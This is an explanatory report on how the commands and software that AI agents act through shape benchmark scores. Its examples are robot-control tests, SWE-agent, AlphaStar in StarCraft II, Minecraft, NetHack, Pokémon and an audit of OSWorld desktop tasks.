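# How action interfaces affect benchmark estimates of what AI agents can do on their own

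## What an action interface is and how it can distort a capability estimate

An action interface is the set of commands an AI model can use to act in an environment, together with the software that carries them out. A language model only produces text, so software has to turn that text into actions such as moving a robot arm, clicking a button or running a program. The people who build AI agents decide how much that software does. For a robot arm, some interfaces accept only a turning force for each motor, while others accept "pick up the cup" and handle everything else.

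Anyone who builds a benchmark for agents (a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts) has to choose an interface. Readers then tend to treat the score as an estimate of what the model can do on its own. If the tasks are dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network, developers may use that estimate to decide on safeguards or release. But a model that scores 80% by choosing among ready-made skills has done something much easier than one that scores 80% by steering motors, and a reader who overlooks the difference can greatly overestimate what the model can do on its own. The estimate can also be too low if the test withholds tools that any real user would have.

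### The loop between model and environment

An agent works in a loop. Software called the observation interface captures information about the environment and passes it to the model, perhaps as a screenshot, a text description or a list of object coordinates. The model replies with text that names an action, and the action interface turns that text into an operation that changes the environment. The loop then repeats with the new state until the agent finishes the task or runs out of budget.

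The harness is all the software around the model, including both interfaces. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent as a model plus a harness, and notes that the model's output is only a proposal that the harness must validate, dispatch and sometimes repair. Small choices in how the harness handles that output can change a score. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes a command in JSON, a structured text format, with one stray comma. A strict parser records a failed action, while a permissive parser recovers the command from the same output and lets the run continue, possibly to success.

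### One task at four levels

A model controlling a robot arm could attempt the instruction "put the cup in the sink" through any of the four interfaces below, ordered from the one that does the least to the one that does the most.

1. Joint torques. The model outputs a turning force for every motor in the arm, many times a second. It has to find the cup in the camera image, allow for the weight of the arm, and squeeze hard enough to hold the cup without crushing it.
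2. Hand positions. The model outputs where the hand should go and how it should tilt, and a standard controller works out the joint movements. The physics of the arm drops out of the problem. Finding the cup and choosing an angle of approach do not.
3. Composed primitives. The model writes a short program out of small general-purpose commands: detect the cup, move to these coordinates, close the gripper. The software does the seeing and the moving, and the model has to put the pieces in the right order and decide what to do when one of them fails.
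4. One named skill. The model outputs "put cup in sink". At this point it is hard to see how a competent language model could go wrong, short of naming the wrong object.

The interface level is how much of the perception and control the interface handles for the model, so it rises down this list. Labels don't reliably indicate the level. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests at the AI company Anthropic, uses "direct control" for both motor torques on some robots and hand motions on a robot arm, which are the first and second levels above. What the model sees can also vary separately from what it can command. A model could set torques given the cup's exact position, or call named skills given only a blurry photo.

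### What an interface can take over

The most obvious way an interface can help an agent is by recognising objects for it. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) presents the same household tasks both as a text game and in a simulator that renders images. In the text game, the agent learns that a mug is on the desk by reading the words "mug 1". In the visual version, a separate neural network first has to find the mug in the image.

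An interface can also locate objects by supplying exact coordinates from inside the simulator. Researchers call this information privileged state because no real sensor would provide it. An interface can also take over fine control. ALFWorld's "go to" command, for example, calls a path planner that uses a map of the room prepared in advance to expand the command into single steps and turns. An interface can take over timing too, by stopping the clock while the model thinks. Berman and colleagues did this in their direct-control tests because controlling a legged robot in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and current models manage less than one.

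To help an agent recover from errors, the software might, for example, reject a faulty command before it does any damage, or let the agent go back to a saved state and try again.

Filtering out impossible actions is the kind of help that is easiest to overlook. *Multi²* (2026) notes that ALFWorld can give the agent a list of the commands that are currently admissible. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) prints a prompt with such a list for the task "put a mug in desk". The twenty options are eighteen pieces of furniture to walk to, plus "inventory" and "look". Because every option is possible, the task becomes a series of multiple-choice questions, and a model that sticks to the list can't waste a turn trying to grab a mug from across the room.

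*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separately measured the effects of several kinds of help on agents controlling simulated robots. The strongest agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex harness, solved 77% of 391 tasks when it had the full simulator state and unlimited resets. It solved 30% of the same tasks when it had only the robot's sensors and, in most cases, no resets. In controlled runs that started from 28%, adding the exact state of every object raised success to 45%, adding resets raised it to 53%, and adding both raised it to 68%. Resets, which let the agent try again, therefore helped more than exact state. Exact state helped little at stages that needed precision, such as a tight fit. Of 91 failures at such stages, a plain second run solved 19%, a run with exact state solved 21%, and a run with resets solved 36%.

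Timing also affected the results. Of the 54 tasks that came in both versions, the same agent solved 23 when the simulator waited for it and 17 when the simulator kept running.

### The interface gap

A score therefore belongs to a model, an interface and an environment together. Write S(model, interface) for the success rate on a fixed set of tasks in a fixed environment. The interface gap is then

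gap = S(model, high) − S(model, low)

where "high" and "low" are two interface levels. The tasks have to be the same on both sides, since otherwise the subtraction mixes the effect of the interface with differences in difficulty.

In ALFWorld, an early example, Shridhar and colleagues trained a small text agent that solved 40% of tasks in familiar rooms and 35% in new ones when it played a text game. In the visual simulator, with an object detector and a path planner converting between text and the simulator, the same agent solved 19% and 10%. With perfect object detection and the ability to teleport between places, it solved 37% and 26%. Object detection and movement therefore accounted for most of the loss in familiar rooms and a bit under two thirds of it in new rooms. The comparison somewhat favors the text game, because they picked the agents that had done best in it and never trained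 them in the visual simulator.

In the *Embodied First Exam*, GPT-6 Astra's score is 48 percentage points lower in the hard setting than in the easy one. The gap for Kimi 3.1 Pro, a weaker model, is only 29 points, but Kimi lost a larger share of its successes. It solved 147 tasks in the easy setting and 34 in the hard one, a drop of about 77%, compared with 62% for Astra. A small gap is evidence of independence only if the model scores high in the easy setting, because a model that fails nearly everything in both settings will also have a gap close to zero.

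Even the ranking of models can depend on the surrounding software. Wang and colleagues ran three leading models in both Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, on 456 tasks with sensors only:

| Model | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34% | 22% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 29% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26% | 25% |

Astra ranks first in one harness and last in the other. Each model made a single attempt per task, and models from other companies ran through an adapter, so the three-point margins in the right-hand column could easily be noise. A twelve-point drop for one model on 456 tasks is less likely to be due to chance.

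Guo and colleagues credit *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) with the first empirical demonstration that the interface alone can change results. The paper tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 bug-fixing tasks from real software projects. The model solved 11.0% of them through a plain Linux command line and 18.0% through an interface with a handful of simple commands for searching code, viewing a file a hundred lines at a time and replacing a range of lines. This interface also checked every edit with a linter, a program that finds mistakes in code, and it discarded invalid edits and prompted the model to try again.

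One of their search tools lowered the score to 12.0%, from 15.7% with no special search tool. The tool copied the style of editors for human programmers and showed results one at a time, and the model used up its budget stepping through every one.

About a year later, the same team dropped most of this interface. According to the SWE-agent project page for its successor, mini-SWE-agent, much of the special interface became unnecessary as models grew more capable. The successor gives the model only a command line and scores above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a different selection of 500 tasks from the same source. SWE-bench now uses this minimal setup to compare models on equal terms. These results suggest that a performance gap between interfaces measured on a 2024 model is a poor guide to the gap for later models, though measuring it for a current model would require running the elaborate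 interface on the same tasks.

### Why no fixed discount works

A small calculation shows why there is no rule of thumb for adjusting scores, such as taking a third off any that came from ready-made skills.

Suppose a model makes a correct plan 90% of the time, and the plan takes ten actions. If the interface executes every action perfectly, the success rate is 90%. If the model has to execute the actions itself, each one works 90% of the time, and a single failure ruins the task, the success rate falls to 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 31%, even though the plans are just as good.

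If each action gets one independent retry, it fails only when both tries fail, which happens 1% of the time. The success rate then rises to 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 81%.

The retry assumes that something notices the failure, and that the failure is fixable. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a formula for the less ideal case. If p is the reliability of an action before any checking, its reliability afterwards is

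p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Here c is the share of errors that the checker catches, and r is the share of caught errors that it repairs. f is the share of correct actions that it wrongly flags, and b is the share of those flagged actions that it then breaks. The independent retry above is the case where c = 1, r = 0.9 and f = 0. If the checker catches only half the errors, reliability per action is 0.945. If it also flags a tenth of the correct actions and breaks half of those, reliability falls back to 0.90, the same as without the checker.

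| Who executes the actions | Reliability per action | Success with 10 actions | Success with 30 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface, perfectly | 1.00 | 90% | 90% |
| Model, no retry | 0.90 | 31% | 4% |
| Model, one independent retry | 0.99 | 81% | 67% |
| Model, checker catches half the errors | 0.945 | 51% | 16% |
| Model, same checker with harmful false alarms | 0.90 | 31% | 4% |

Every row starts from the same high-level score of 90%, but the factor needed to correct that score is 0.90 in one case and 0.04 in another. The correction depends on how long the task is, how reliable the model's own actions are and how often it can recover from errors. The high-level score includes none of this information.

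Real agents don't behave this neatly. The assumption of equal steps is the smaller problem, since *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gets the same exponential decline from a constant risk of failure per unit of task length, without cutting the task into equal pieces. The assumption that steps are independent is more doubtful. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated planning (deciding which steps to take) from execution (carrying them out) by giving models the complete plan. The models only had to repeatedly look up a number in a supplied dictionary and add it to a running total. Nearly all of them got the first step right, but the best model in that experiment fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong answers in a model's history, its later answers got worse, though models that reason at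 length before answering were mostly unaffected.

This undermines the assumption of independent retries in particular, because a retry always follows a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites figures for SWE-agent running on GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a first failed edit. Part of that drop is probably because the edits that fail first are often the hard ones. If the retry in the example worked 57.2% of the time instead of 90%, overall success would be about 58%, not 81%. *LEAD* (2026) finds that errors in long reasoning tasks concentrate on a few hard steps. If the model can't do one of the ten actions at all, no number of retries will help.

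Dependence can also have the opposite effect. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that errors are positively correlated across steps and concludes that long tasks fail more often than the independent calculation predicts. That conclusion depends on what is held fixed. If the average reliability per step stays the same, errors concentrated in a few runs leave more of the other runs with no errors. The 31% and 81% therefore show how sensitive the result is, but should not be read as forecasts for any actual robot.

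### What a high-level score is evidence for

Say a model scores 90% on kitchen tasks through named skills. People might draw at least three different conclusions from this.

They might conclude that the model plans well, meaning that it picks sensible skills in a sensible order. This is mostly fair. A high-level test is arguably better for measuring planning than a low-level one, where clumsy execution would hide good plans. In the example above, the systems that score 31% and 90% have the same planner. The main problem arises when the interface does some of the planning itself, as a list of admissible actions does.

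They might conclude that the tested system, model and harness together, completes 90% of these tasks. The test measured exactly that, so the conclusion holds regardless of which part was responsible for the successes. Zhu and colleagues similarly distinguish between asking which model contributes more under a fixed harness and asking which product performs best from end to end. Both questions are reasonable, but they have different answers.

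Or they might conclude that the model could do the job autonomously when deployed in a kitchen where nobody has programmed a "put cup in sink" skill. Only this conclusion is weakened if deployment lacks the interface, sometimes greatly. If the deployed robot has the same skills, the interface is no reason to discount the score, although real kitchens will differ from the test in many other ways. Developers sometimes state this limit themselves. When Anthropic had Claude models operate a real robot dog in 2026, it noted that none of the tasks involved the harder, low-level parts of robot control.

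### The reverse error

Hardly anyone who deploys a model on a robot dog will ask it to set motor torques, because walking controllers are already available for most commercial robot dogs. The low-level score therefore doesn't reflect how models will usually be used. Berman and colleagues conclude that a model needs only access to a competent controller to act in the world, so tests of the model in isolation will understate what it can do inside a complete robotic system. If a test is meant to find out whether a model could cause harm, an estimate that is too low is at least as worrying as one that is too high.

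Good interfaces are also getting easier to provide. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on MHS, a framework from Anthropic that connects language models, including other developers' models, to laboratory and factory equipment through a common set of commands. Anthropic said that companies could do in minutes or hours what used to take specialists weeks or months. For ordinary software, *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) argues that developers should redesign their programs so that machines can call them directly, instead of making agents use screens built for people. To the extent that developers do this, a benchmark that makes a model click through menus will underestimate what the model can do at work.

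A capable model may also be able to build the missing interface. The *Embodied First Exam* includes a soccer match in which the agent controls two humanoid robots joint by joint. In one version, the agent got a graphics processor, a training library and an example of how to use them. It trained a separate network to control the robots in 17 of 20 attempts and won in four, each time with a trained network. In the version without these resources, agents wrote walking motions by hand and lost or drew all 20 matches. The two versions differ in several ways, and Wang and colleagues say that this one task can't show which difference mattered. Still, an evaluator who discounts a score because the deployment site has no ready-made skills should check whether the model would have the time and computing power to make some.

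## Video games played through named skills or through key presses

Games are convenient for measuring the interface gap because the software records the score and anyone can rerun the same level with a different set of commands. They have also led to some of the most heated arguments about what a score shows, including one about StarCraft II in 2019.

### AlphaStar's view and speed

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which each player builds bases, gathers resources and commands an army. A human player sees one part of the map in detail at a time and has to move a camera to manage anything elsewhere. In December 2018, AlphaStar, a program from Google's AI lab DeepMind, won all five games against each of two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz.

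According to DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, the program received a list of all visible units and their properties across the whole map, so it did not have to move a camera. It also sent commands straight to the game engine, so it could not misclick. DeepMind argued that AlphaStar nevertheless played at human speed. It averaged about 280 actions per minute, while its opponents MaNa and TLO averaged 390 and 678, and it took about a third of a second to react. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar won the matches through better decisions rather than faster clicking, quicker reactions or the interface.

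Five days later DeepMind clarified that the way TLO used his keyboard had inflated his figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, checked the replays to see when those bursts happened. In the game he examined most closely, MaNa's fastest moments came early, when he was switching between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar's came in battle. Human professionals playing each other typically peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute during combat, measured over five seconds, and Korzekwa couldn't say with confidence that anyone had managed more than 400 to 450 useful ones. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more in every game it won against MaNa, without wasted clicks. Korzekwa thinks speed probably decided the matches, but that this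 is harder to prove than many of DeepMind's critics assumed.

The effect of the camera is harder to judge. DeepMind trained another version that had to move a camera, and it almost matched the original on an internal leaderboard. That comparison can measure the effect of the camera but not the effect of speed, because the agents were playing other agents that could act just as fast. MaNa then beat a prototype of the camera version in a live match. But the prototype had trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that had beaten him, and agents with seven days of training had lost 94% of their games against those agents. The loss may have been due to the camera, the short training, or a weakness that MaNa had learned to exploit.

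DeepMind then changed AlphaStar to play through a camera and take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, according to its second announcement, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (October 2019). The game's counter can record one of these actions as up to three, so the cap isn't directly comparable with Korzekwa's figures. In replays that players believed to be AlphaStar's, he saw peaks of at most 380 actions per minute, and those came outside combat.

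This version played anonymously on the game's public ladder. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) reports that it ranked above 99.8% of rated human players and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three of the game's races. That is an excellent result, but less dramatic than ten straight wins against professionals. Before the final results came out, Korzekwa roughly estimated that AlphaStar would not have been the favorite in a rematch with TLO. The program also still had some help from its interface. It read a list of units instead of the screen, and it could select units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a human can, although it did not seem to exploit this in practice.

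None of these public results measures the interface gap, because the training, races and opponents changed along with the interface. Vinyals and colleagues ran a closer comparison on agents that had only learned to imitate human games. Against the game's built-in "Elite" bot, these agents won 96% of the time without the camera restriction and 87% with it, so the restriction roughly tripled their losses. The bot is only about as good as a mid-ranking amateur, so the comparison is weak evidence about matches against professionals.

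### Minecraft through a programming library

The gap between named skills and key presses was much greater in Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things from them. *Video PreTraining* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) trained a network on about 70,000 hours of online gameplay video. The network saw only the screen and acted through the keyboard and mouse twenty times a second. After further training by trial and error, it made a diamond pickaxe, which takes a long series of steps starting with chopping wood, in 2.5% of ten-minute attempts.

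Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) went the other way in *Voyager*. The language model GPT-4 wrote short programs that called Mineflayer, a programming library for Minecraft bots, and the system stored the programs that worked so that it could use them again. GPT-4 never saw the screen. The library and the code around it did the following for the model:

- They reported its position, health and belongings, along with nearby blocks and creatures, as text.
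- They looked up the nearest block of a given type in the game's map data, even if other blocks hid it from view.
- They planned a route to it and steered the character there.
- They swung the pickaxe until the block broke, and carried out crafting, smelting and fighting on request.

In Voyager, GPT-4 still had to pick goals, put the steps in a workable order and fix its own programs when they failed. It did this well enough for Voyager to collect 3.3 times as many different items as earlier kinds of language agent, and to make a diamond tool in one of three runs. Those agents used the same library, so the comparison is good evidence for Voyager's way of planning and storing skills.

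The gap between one run in three and 2.5% is not evidence that GPT-4 was better at Minecraft than the network trained on video. The Voyager paper declines to compare its agent with agents that play from pixels, explaining that the work was not trying to solve perception or motor control.

### GameWorld: almost no gap

*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two interfaces on the same 34 browser games, with five tasks per game. The games ranged from 2048 and Minesweeper to Pac-Man and a Minecraft clone.

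In one version the model sends keyboard and mouse commands, and in the other it picks from a list of named actions, such as "jump right", which a fixed program translates into key presses. In both versions, the model sees the same kind of screenshot, the game pauses while the model chooses an action, and each attempt is limited to 100 actions. Scores come from the game's internal variables, so no second model has to judge a picture. The model succeeds at a task if it reaches a target, such as a number of coins. Progress measures how far it got from the starting value towards that target at its best point in the attempt.

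Thirteen models took part, all of them weaker than the best models of late 2026, and five played through both interfaces:

| Model | Success, keyboard and mouse | Success, named actions | Progress, keyboard and mouse | Progress, named actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.4% | 20.6% | 38.3% | 39.3% |
| Seed-1.8 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 39.8% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 15.9% | 16.5% | 33.6% | 35.4% |
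| Qwen3-VL-235B | 14.1% | 13.5% | 31.4% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.9% | 12.4% | 30.8% | 30.6% |

The gap in progress is below two points for all five models, and three of them make more progress with the keyboard. Most of the gap is probably noise. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the whole benchmark ten times with the two smaller Qwen models, and the average gap was 0.2 points for one and 0.3 for the other. Overall progress varied by about a point from one repeat to the next.

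GameWorld compares two interfaces that work at nearly the same level, so its results don't show that interfaces hardly matter in games. Its named actions mostly rename keys. In 2048, "move up" replaces the up arrow, and in Flappy Bird, "flap" replaces the space bar. The rules forbid bigger actions, and when a model tried to call "craft a workbench", the software rejected the command as invalid. The interfaces differ more in a few games, such as Minesweeper, where one accepts the name of a square and the other requires a click at the right spot on the screen. Even among the puzzle games as a group, the results are mixed. Claude's progress rose from 43.8% to 51.5% with named actions, while Seed's fell from 52.0% to 48.7%.

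Named actions did seem to make memory slightly more useful. When Qwen3-VL-235B was also given its last two turns, its progress rose from 30.0% to 30.6% with named actions and fell from 30.3% to 28.7% with the keyboard and mouse. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a record of named actions is easier to interpret than a record of raw inputs. That is plausible, but the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

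The models had weaknesses that neither interface made up for. A person with no experience of the games, limited to the same 100 actions, completed 55% of the tasks, while the best model completed 21%. Under both interfaces, the models did comparatively well at games of symbolic reasoning and quick reactions, and badly at basic timing and open-ended games.

### NetHack: a large gap, before and after training

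NetHack is a dungeon game, drawn in text characters, with more than 50 floors. A full game takes tens of thousands of turns, and one mistake can end it. For *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) wrote a library of 78 NetHack skills, with names like "explore", "descend stairs" and "fight melee". Each skill is a program that reads the game state, stores the map and issues as many basic commands as it needs. It returns control when it finishes, or earlier if the character gets hurt or a new enemy comes within reach.

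They tested 14 language models with basic commands only, with skills only, and with both. All three versions described the game to the model in text and kept the same map memory, so the comparison isolates the action interface fairly well. (It also means that even the lowest level here spares the model from reading a screen.) These are the averages across the models, without any extra training:

| | Basic commands | Both | Skills |
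|---|---|---|---|
| Progress towards winning | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Deepest floor reached | 1.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

The progress figure uses records of human games to estimate how likely a player who has reached a given point is to win, so 100% means winning. Skills nearly tripled performance by this measure, but every model was still far from finishing the game. GPT-5, the strongest model, reached the fourth floor in 84% of games with skills and 3% without.

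The contrast with GameWorld arises because a NetHack skill replaces a whole series of decisions, while a GameWorld action replaces one key press. NetHack agents with skills needed only about a fifth as many model calls per game. The number of decisions a command replaces seems to matter much more than whether it has a meaningful name.

One might expect training to close the gap, since a model that practices with basic commands could learn for itself what the skills do. Cupiał and colleagues tested this on two small models using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behavior, in this case for raising its game score:

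| Model and interface | Progress before | Progress after | Floor before | Floor after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, basic commands | 0.12% | 1.54% | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 0.90% | 3.37% | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, skills | 1.59% | 3.45% | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, basic commands | 0.29% | 1.94% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, both | 0.94% | 3.64% | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, skills | 1.49% | 4.36% | 2.5 | 5.5 |

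The paper's headline claim is that training widens the gap, because agents with skills gained 7.2 times as many floors from it as agents with basic commands. This is true for depth, but on progress towards winning, agents with skills gained only about 1.5 times as much. The gap in progress still grew in percentage points, but the ratio between the two groups' scores fell from 13 to about 2 for Llama and from 5 to about 2 for Qwen. After training, agents with basic commands progressed about as far towards winning as untrained agents with the full skill library, or somewhat further in Qwen's case.

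The two measures can differ because progress counts either depth or the character's experience level, whichever is more promising. The agents with basic commands barely went any deeper, so they presumably improved by fighting on the upper floors. The comparison also gives each interface the same number of training updates, not the same amount of play. One decision with skills covers more of the game, so the agents with skills probably played more of it during training.

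Agents given both skills and basic commands made 95% as much progress as agents given skills alone, at more than twice the cost. But they could handle situations that the skill library didn't cover. In one game, GPT-5 got stuck in a vault where a guard demanded that it drop its gold, and the skill library had no command for this. After several useless calls, GPT-5 dropped the gold using basic commands, walked out along the corridor and went back to using "explore". Some weaker models did much worse with the longer list of commands. Gemma3-12B made 0.89% progress with skills alone and 0.13% with both.

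Removing parts of the skill library confirmed how much the agents depended on it. Without the skills for exploration and navigation, which include taking the stairs, an agent that could use only skills made hardly any progress. An agent that also had basic commands did worse without them too, but its performance generally fell less.

### Pokémon and its harnesses

In 2025, language models played the original Pokémon games through very different harnesses. Anthropic reported in February that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten three of the game's eight gym leaders. The model received images of the screen, had a basic memory, and could press buttons or call a function that moved the character around the screen.

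In May, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue with much more help. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, had built a harness that read the game's memory and gave the model a text version of its surroundings and a map of where it had been. Zhang warned viewers not to compare the two models, because they had different tools and received different information.

Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) says that the model played part of the game without any images and did about as well as before. It evidently got most of its information about the game from text, and the same report says that it had trouble using the raw pixels. It would therefore be reasonable to discount the result because the agent had a text map, at least if the claim is that Gemini can play from the screen. The agent's "pathfinder" is not a good reason to discount it, because this tool was a second copy of Gemini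 with its own instructions, which worked out routes through mazes by reasoning over the text map.

The first run took 813 hours, and Zhang kept changing the harness throughout. A second run with the finished harness took about 406 hours. The improvements to the harness probably account for some of the difference, but two runs aren't enough to tell how much.

### Do games measure strategy?

Some readers will object that people study games to find out whether a machine can plan, so the interface may as well take care of the motor skills. They can point to chess, where nobody thinks less of a program because a human moves the pieces for it.

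In chess, an agent that doesn't have to move the pieces itself still faces the same problem, because the best move doesn't depend on how it is carried out. Something similar is true of 2048. A high-level interface is also a sound choice for comparing planners, as Voyager does, provided every planner gets the same library.

StarCraft is different because the strategies worth planning depend on what a player can execute. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft 2 Grandmaster level*, TLO, who advised DeepMind on the later speed limits, called AlphaStar's earlier style "a little bit degenerate", with the agent often favoring a single type of unit and ending the game with one perfectly executed attack. He saw more varied strategies after the speed limits came in. Vinyals and colleagues similarly found that loosening the speed limit made the agents weaker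 overall. They suspect that the agents learned to perfect small maneuvers instead of learning a range of strategies. Deciding where to look is also a strategic decision in StarCraft, and an interface that shows the whole map removes that decision.

NetHack and Pokémon require hardly any motor skill that an interface could take over, since both games wait for the player and how a button is pressed makes no difference. The NetHack library supplies partly navigation and partly knowledge of the game. Its skills include going to a choke point, where fewer enemies can attack at once, and dipping a sword in a fountain to obtain Excalibur, a trick that many human players learn from a guide. Cupiał and colleagues drew on human knowledge of the game to write these skills. A model that picks "dip for Excalibur" from a menu may be planning well, but some of the strategy came from the people who wrote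 the menu.

So the reply works when the interface removes only execution and execution doesn't affect which plans are good. DeepMind went further in January 2019, claiming that strategy, rather than speed or the interface, explained AlphaStar's wins over professionals. It had good evidence that AlphaStar could beat professionals through the interface it had, but to support the further claim it needed matches against them with both speed and view restricted. The only match at the time that restricted the view to the camera was against a half-trained prototype, which still had the old speed limits and lost to MaNa.

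## OSWorld and desktop tasks that can be completed without the screen

OSWorld is a widely used test of whether AI models can use a desktop computer. Its scores are hard to interpret because an agent limited to the mouse and keyboard can still open a terminal (a window for typed commands) and do much of its work there without using the program it was supposed to operate. An ordinary computer is harder to restrict than a game, where the benchmark's designer can decide exactly which commands the player has.

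### How OSWorld works

*OSWorld* (2024), from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, has 369 tasks. XLANG Lab lets testers leave out eight that depend on Google Drive, so many results cover 361. In each task, the agent gets a short instruction and a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The agent might have to add page numbers to a document, duplicate two slides or change the background of a picture. Most tasks take a person a few minutes.

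In OSWorld, the agent acts by writing Python code for pyautogui, a library that controls the mouse and keyboard. To press a "Save" button, it might write `pyautogui.click(412, 88)`, where the numbers are a position on the screen. When the agent finishes, a script checks the final state of the machine, such as the contents of a saved file, but not how the agent got there. About 8% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent passes those by reporting that they can't be done.

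According to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* project page, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model of 2024 completed 12.24%. The models struggled mainly with knowing how the programs work and with grounding, which means finding the spot on the screen that matches a description such as "the Save button".

An accessibility tree, a text list of the elements on the screen, makes grounding much easier. Operating systems provide it mainly for screen readers, which read the display aloud to blind users. *Agent S* (2024), an early desktop agent, received this list along with a screenshot, and so did the OSWorld baseline it was compared with, whose list included coordinates. A model given "button, Save, (412, 88)" only has to copy the numbers, while a model given just a screenshot has to recognize the icon and estimate its position.

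The tree therefore gives the model some information it would otherwise have to get from the screenshot, but the model still has to decide what to press. Real desktops supply the tree too, so it isn't privileged state. The tree is also incomplete, so *Agent S* ran text-recognition software on the screenshots to supplement it. A list of buttons also shows little of what is in a photo that the agent has to edit.

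### Epoch AI's audit

The research group Epoch AI reviewed all 361 OSWorld tasks when the best scores were approaching 70%. It found that about 15% need only a terminal. Another 30% are meant to be done through the windows, menus and buttons of the graphical user interface (GUI), but an agent can replace much of the clicking with typed commands and Python scripts. Together, these two groups make up almost half of the benchmark, or roughly 160 tasks.

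Some of the terminal tasks are clearly meant to be done in a terminal. In one, the user asks for help force-quitting a frozen word processor "from the command line". In another, the agent has to install an extension in the code editor VS Code, which it can do through the menus or with a single command. Epoch AI considers such tasks appropriate, since using a terminal is part of using a computer. But a model could gain several points on OSWorld by getting better at typed commands, without getting better at using the screen.

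One of the two authors classified every task to produce these figures, and the other reviewed a random sample. The percentages reflect how often they agreed. The figures are judgments about what an agent could do, and Epoch AI did not count how often agents took the shortcut.

The audit also found problems that have nothing to do with the terminal:

- About 10% of the tasks have serious errors. In one price calculation, the stored answer is 24.93, while Epoch AI got 25.27. Another task asks the agent to zoom out "a little bit" but accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%.
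- About 10% rely on live websites, so they can become harder or impossible when a site changes.
- Many instructions are ambiguous. "Align the first textbox to the right" could refer to the text or to the box, and Epoch AI's two authors disagreed about whether the meaning was clear enough.

OSWorld has also changed over time. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that the group spent about two months on some 300 reported problems, mostly repairing the scoring scripts and rewording tasks only when absolutely necessary. Epoch AI, by contrast, reports that the update changed most of the instructions, and that another 10% have changed since. A model may therefore score higher than its predecessor partly because the test became easier.

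### One spreadsheet task done both ways

One of Epoch AI's examples starts with a spreadsheet open in LibreOffice Calc. The agent has to fill each blank cell in the range B1:E30 with the value from the cell directly above it.

An agent working through the screen could find the first blank cell in the screenshot, copy the cell above it, select the gap and paste. It would repeat this for every gap in four columns, scrolling if thirty rows don't fit on the screen, and then save the file. Every click has to land on the right row, because an error of one cell copies the wrong value or overwrites a good one. A more skilled user could do this faster, but would need to know the program's menus.

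An agent working through the terminal has to find out which file is open. After that, a few lines of Python are enough:

```python
from openpyxl import load_workbook
book = load_workbook("file.xlsx")
sheet = book.active
for row in range(2, 31):
    for col in "BCDE":
        if sheet[f"{col}{row}"].value is None:
            sheet[f"{col}{row}"] = sheet[f"{col}{row-1}"].value
book.save("file.xlsx")
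```

The loop runs from top to bottom, so a value also carries down through consecutive blanks. The agent never has to find a cell on the screen, but it must account for the open window, which still shows the old contents. Saving from that window later could undo the work.

Both agents pass if they leave the right values in the file. That is the correct result for someone who just wants the spreadsheet filled in. But only the agent that used the screen provides much evidence about whether the model can operate an unfamiliar program that has no scripting library.

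### Coding agents on OSWorld-Verified

In May 2026, *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) tested how far agents can get with typed commands. The experiment placed the coding agents Codex and Claude Code inside the OSWorld machines and gave them the instructions as written. Neither got a GUI-control policy, meaning a component specialized in operating the screen. The blog post compares them with scores for the same models working from screenshots:

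| Model | From screenshots | As a coding agent | As a coding agent, after an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 54.0% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 49.9% | 68.5% |

Coding agents can complete at least half of OSWorld, a benchmark designed for the screen, which is slightly more than Epoch AI's figure of 45%. If the audited scores are right, they can complete about 70%. In that case, 45% was too low as an estimate of how much of OSWorld coding agents can complete, perhaps because the agents were better at finding workarounds than the auditors expected.

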